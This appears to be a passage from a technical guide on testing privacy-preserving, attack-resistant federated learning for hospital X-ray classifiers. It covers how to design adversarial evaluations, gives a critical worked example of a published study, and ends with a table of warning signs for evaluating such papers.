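A test with corrupted hospitals should vary how many there are, how they attack and how the honest hospitals' data differ. The hospitals could try f = 1, 5 and 8 corrupted hospitals, using 8 to see what happens if their assumption about f is wrong. They could divide the public X-rays evenly, by scanner and by diagnosis. Five attacks would be a reasonable minimum: label flipping, "A Little Is Enough", Min-Max, an attack tailored to the aggregation rule and a backdoor for a rare form of the disease. Testing every combination with and without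 privacy noise would take 90 training runs. Six more runs without attackers would show how much the defence harms the model when every hospital is honest.

The attackers in a test should know the noise level, so that they can hide harmful updates among the noisy honest ones. Attackers who ignore the noise might choose a much smaller change, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

The tester should record accuracy in the last round as well as the best one, and report accuracy on the rare form of the disease separately, because a backdoor aimed at that form would not show up in overall accuracy.

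### Letting the attackers cooperate

After the separate tests, the corrupted hospitals should poison the training data to help the other attackers. They could add wrongly labelled copies of the canaries and then repeat the membership test. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detection limit is still 0.27%, so a clearly higher detection rate would disprove the guarantee.

Poisoning can also make evasion easier. In their survey of colluding attackers, Duddu and colleagues list three earlier papers that found this, and suggest that poisoned records make the training data more varied in ways that weaken the model on unusual cases. The hospitals should therefore repeat the evasion tests on a classifier trained with five corrupted members. They should also let an outside user copy the classifier through queries and use the copy to prepare adversarial X-rays. Duddu and colleagues found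 this combination in earlier work too.

### A worked example

Testing a joint defence needs a comparison of several versions of the system: plain averaging, privacy alone, robustness alone, both together, and training without attackers. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, ran a small study of this kind for banks and hospitals. It used 12,000 artificial records, about 30% of them in a minority class representing fraud or disease. Twenty clients trained for 60 rounds, and five corrupted clients among them sent their honest update multiplied by −2. The joint method clips each client's update, adds noise to it and combines the updates with a trimmed mean.

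The F1 score combines the share of minority cases that a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are minority cases. The last column below estimates how many of the roughly 720 minority cases in the test set each model found, calculated from its accuracy and F1. The last two rows show simple rules for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Minority cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, attacked | 0.677 | 0.030 | 12 |
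| Privacy noise only, attacked | 0.663 | 0.024 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean only, attacked | 0.767 | 0.393 | 181 |
| Joint method, attacked | 0.651 | 0.119 | 57 |
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 | 496 |
| Call every case healthy | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Call every case diseased | 0.30 | 0.46 | 720 |

The joint method is slightly less accurate than no defence, although Nayak rightly points out that its F1 is about four times as high. It still misses an estimated 92% of the minority cases, and calling every case healthy would be more accurate. By the same estimate, only about a quarter of the cases it flags are correct, which is worse than picking cases at random, since 30% of all cases are minority cases. Its loss of 1.028 is also well above the 0.61 that would come from predicting a 30% chance of the minority class for every case.

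The trimmed mean alone found about three times as many minority cases as the joint method, so the privacy noise removed most of the benefit of robust aggregation. That might be acceptable in return for strong privacy, but the noise was too weak to provide it. Nayak's approximate formula is

ε ≈ (q/σ)√(2T ln(1/δ)),

where q is the chance that a client takes part in a round. With q = 1/20, σ = 0.2, T = 60 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives about 9.3. But all 20 clients take part in every round, so q should be 1, which gives 186. The formula also leaves out a term that dominates when there is so little noise. Using ρ = T/(2σ²) = 750 and the conversion that Daly and colleagues use for Google's keyboard, ε comes to about 940. Nayak does advise using a precise numerical method in practice.

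The attack was also fairly weak. If all honest updates were the same, 15 honest clients and five attackers would produce a plain average of (15 − 10)/20, or a quarter of the honest update, still in the right direction. With seven attackers, the average would be (13 − 14)/20, which points in the wrong direction. This fits Nayak's finding that the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 0.32 when 35% of clients were corrupted. Among the 50 hospitals, five such attackers would only slow training to 70% of normal speed, so this attack would be a poor test of their defence.

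Nayak did not try membership inference or gradient inversion, so the study has no measurement of privacy. The attackers did not adapt to the trimmed mean or the noise, and Nayak did not test the finished model on altered inputs. The main table also has no result for the joint method without attackers, which would separate the effect of the defence from the damage done by the attack. The study is useful evidence that noise can weaken robust aggregation, but it does not show that the joint method protects either privacy or accuracy well enough for a hospital.

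### Warning signs

The following signs in a paper or a product description should prompt further questions.

| Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The accuracy, the ε and the robustness figures come from different models | What does a single model achieve on all three? |
| ε appears without δ, the unit it protects or the sampling method | Does it protect a record, a patient or a whole client, and who takes part in each round? |
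| A low audit result serves as proof of privacy | What could the auditor see, and would the audit have caught a planted error? |
| The privacy test reports only an average over all records | How exposed are the canaries? |
| The DP-SGD baseline is much less accurate than the new method | What happens when both have the same accuracy? |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients, or a larger r does not lower accuracy | Is the network masking its gradients? |
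| The defence is random, but the tester tried each image once | Did the attack average over the randomness and resubmit images? |
| Corrupted clients use one simple attack and ignore the noise | What can they do if they know the aggregation rule and the noise level? |
| Every client has similar data | Does the defence still work when clients' data differ? |
| The paper reports only overall accuracy or the best round | How many rare cases does the final model find, and would a constant answer do better? |
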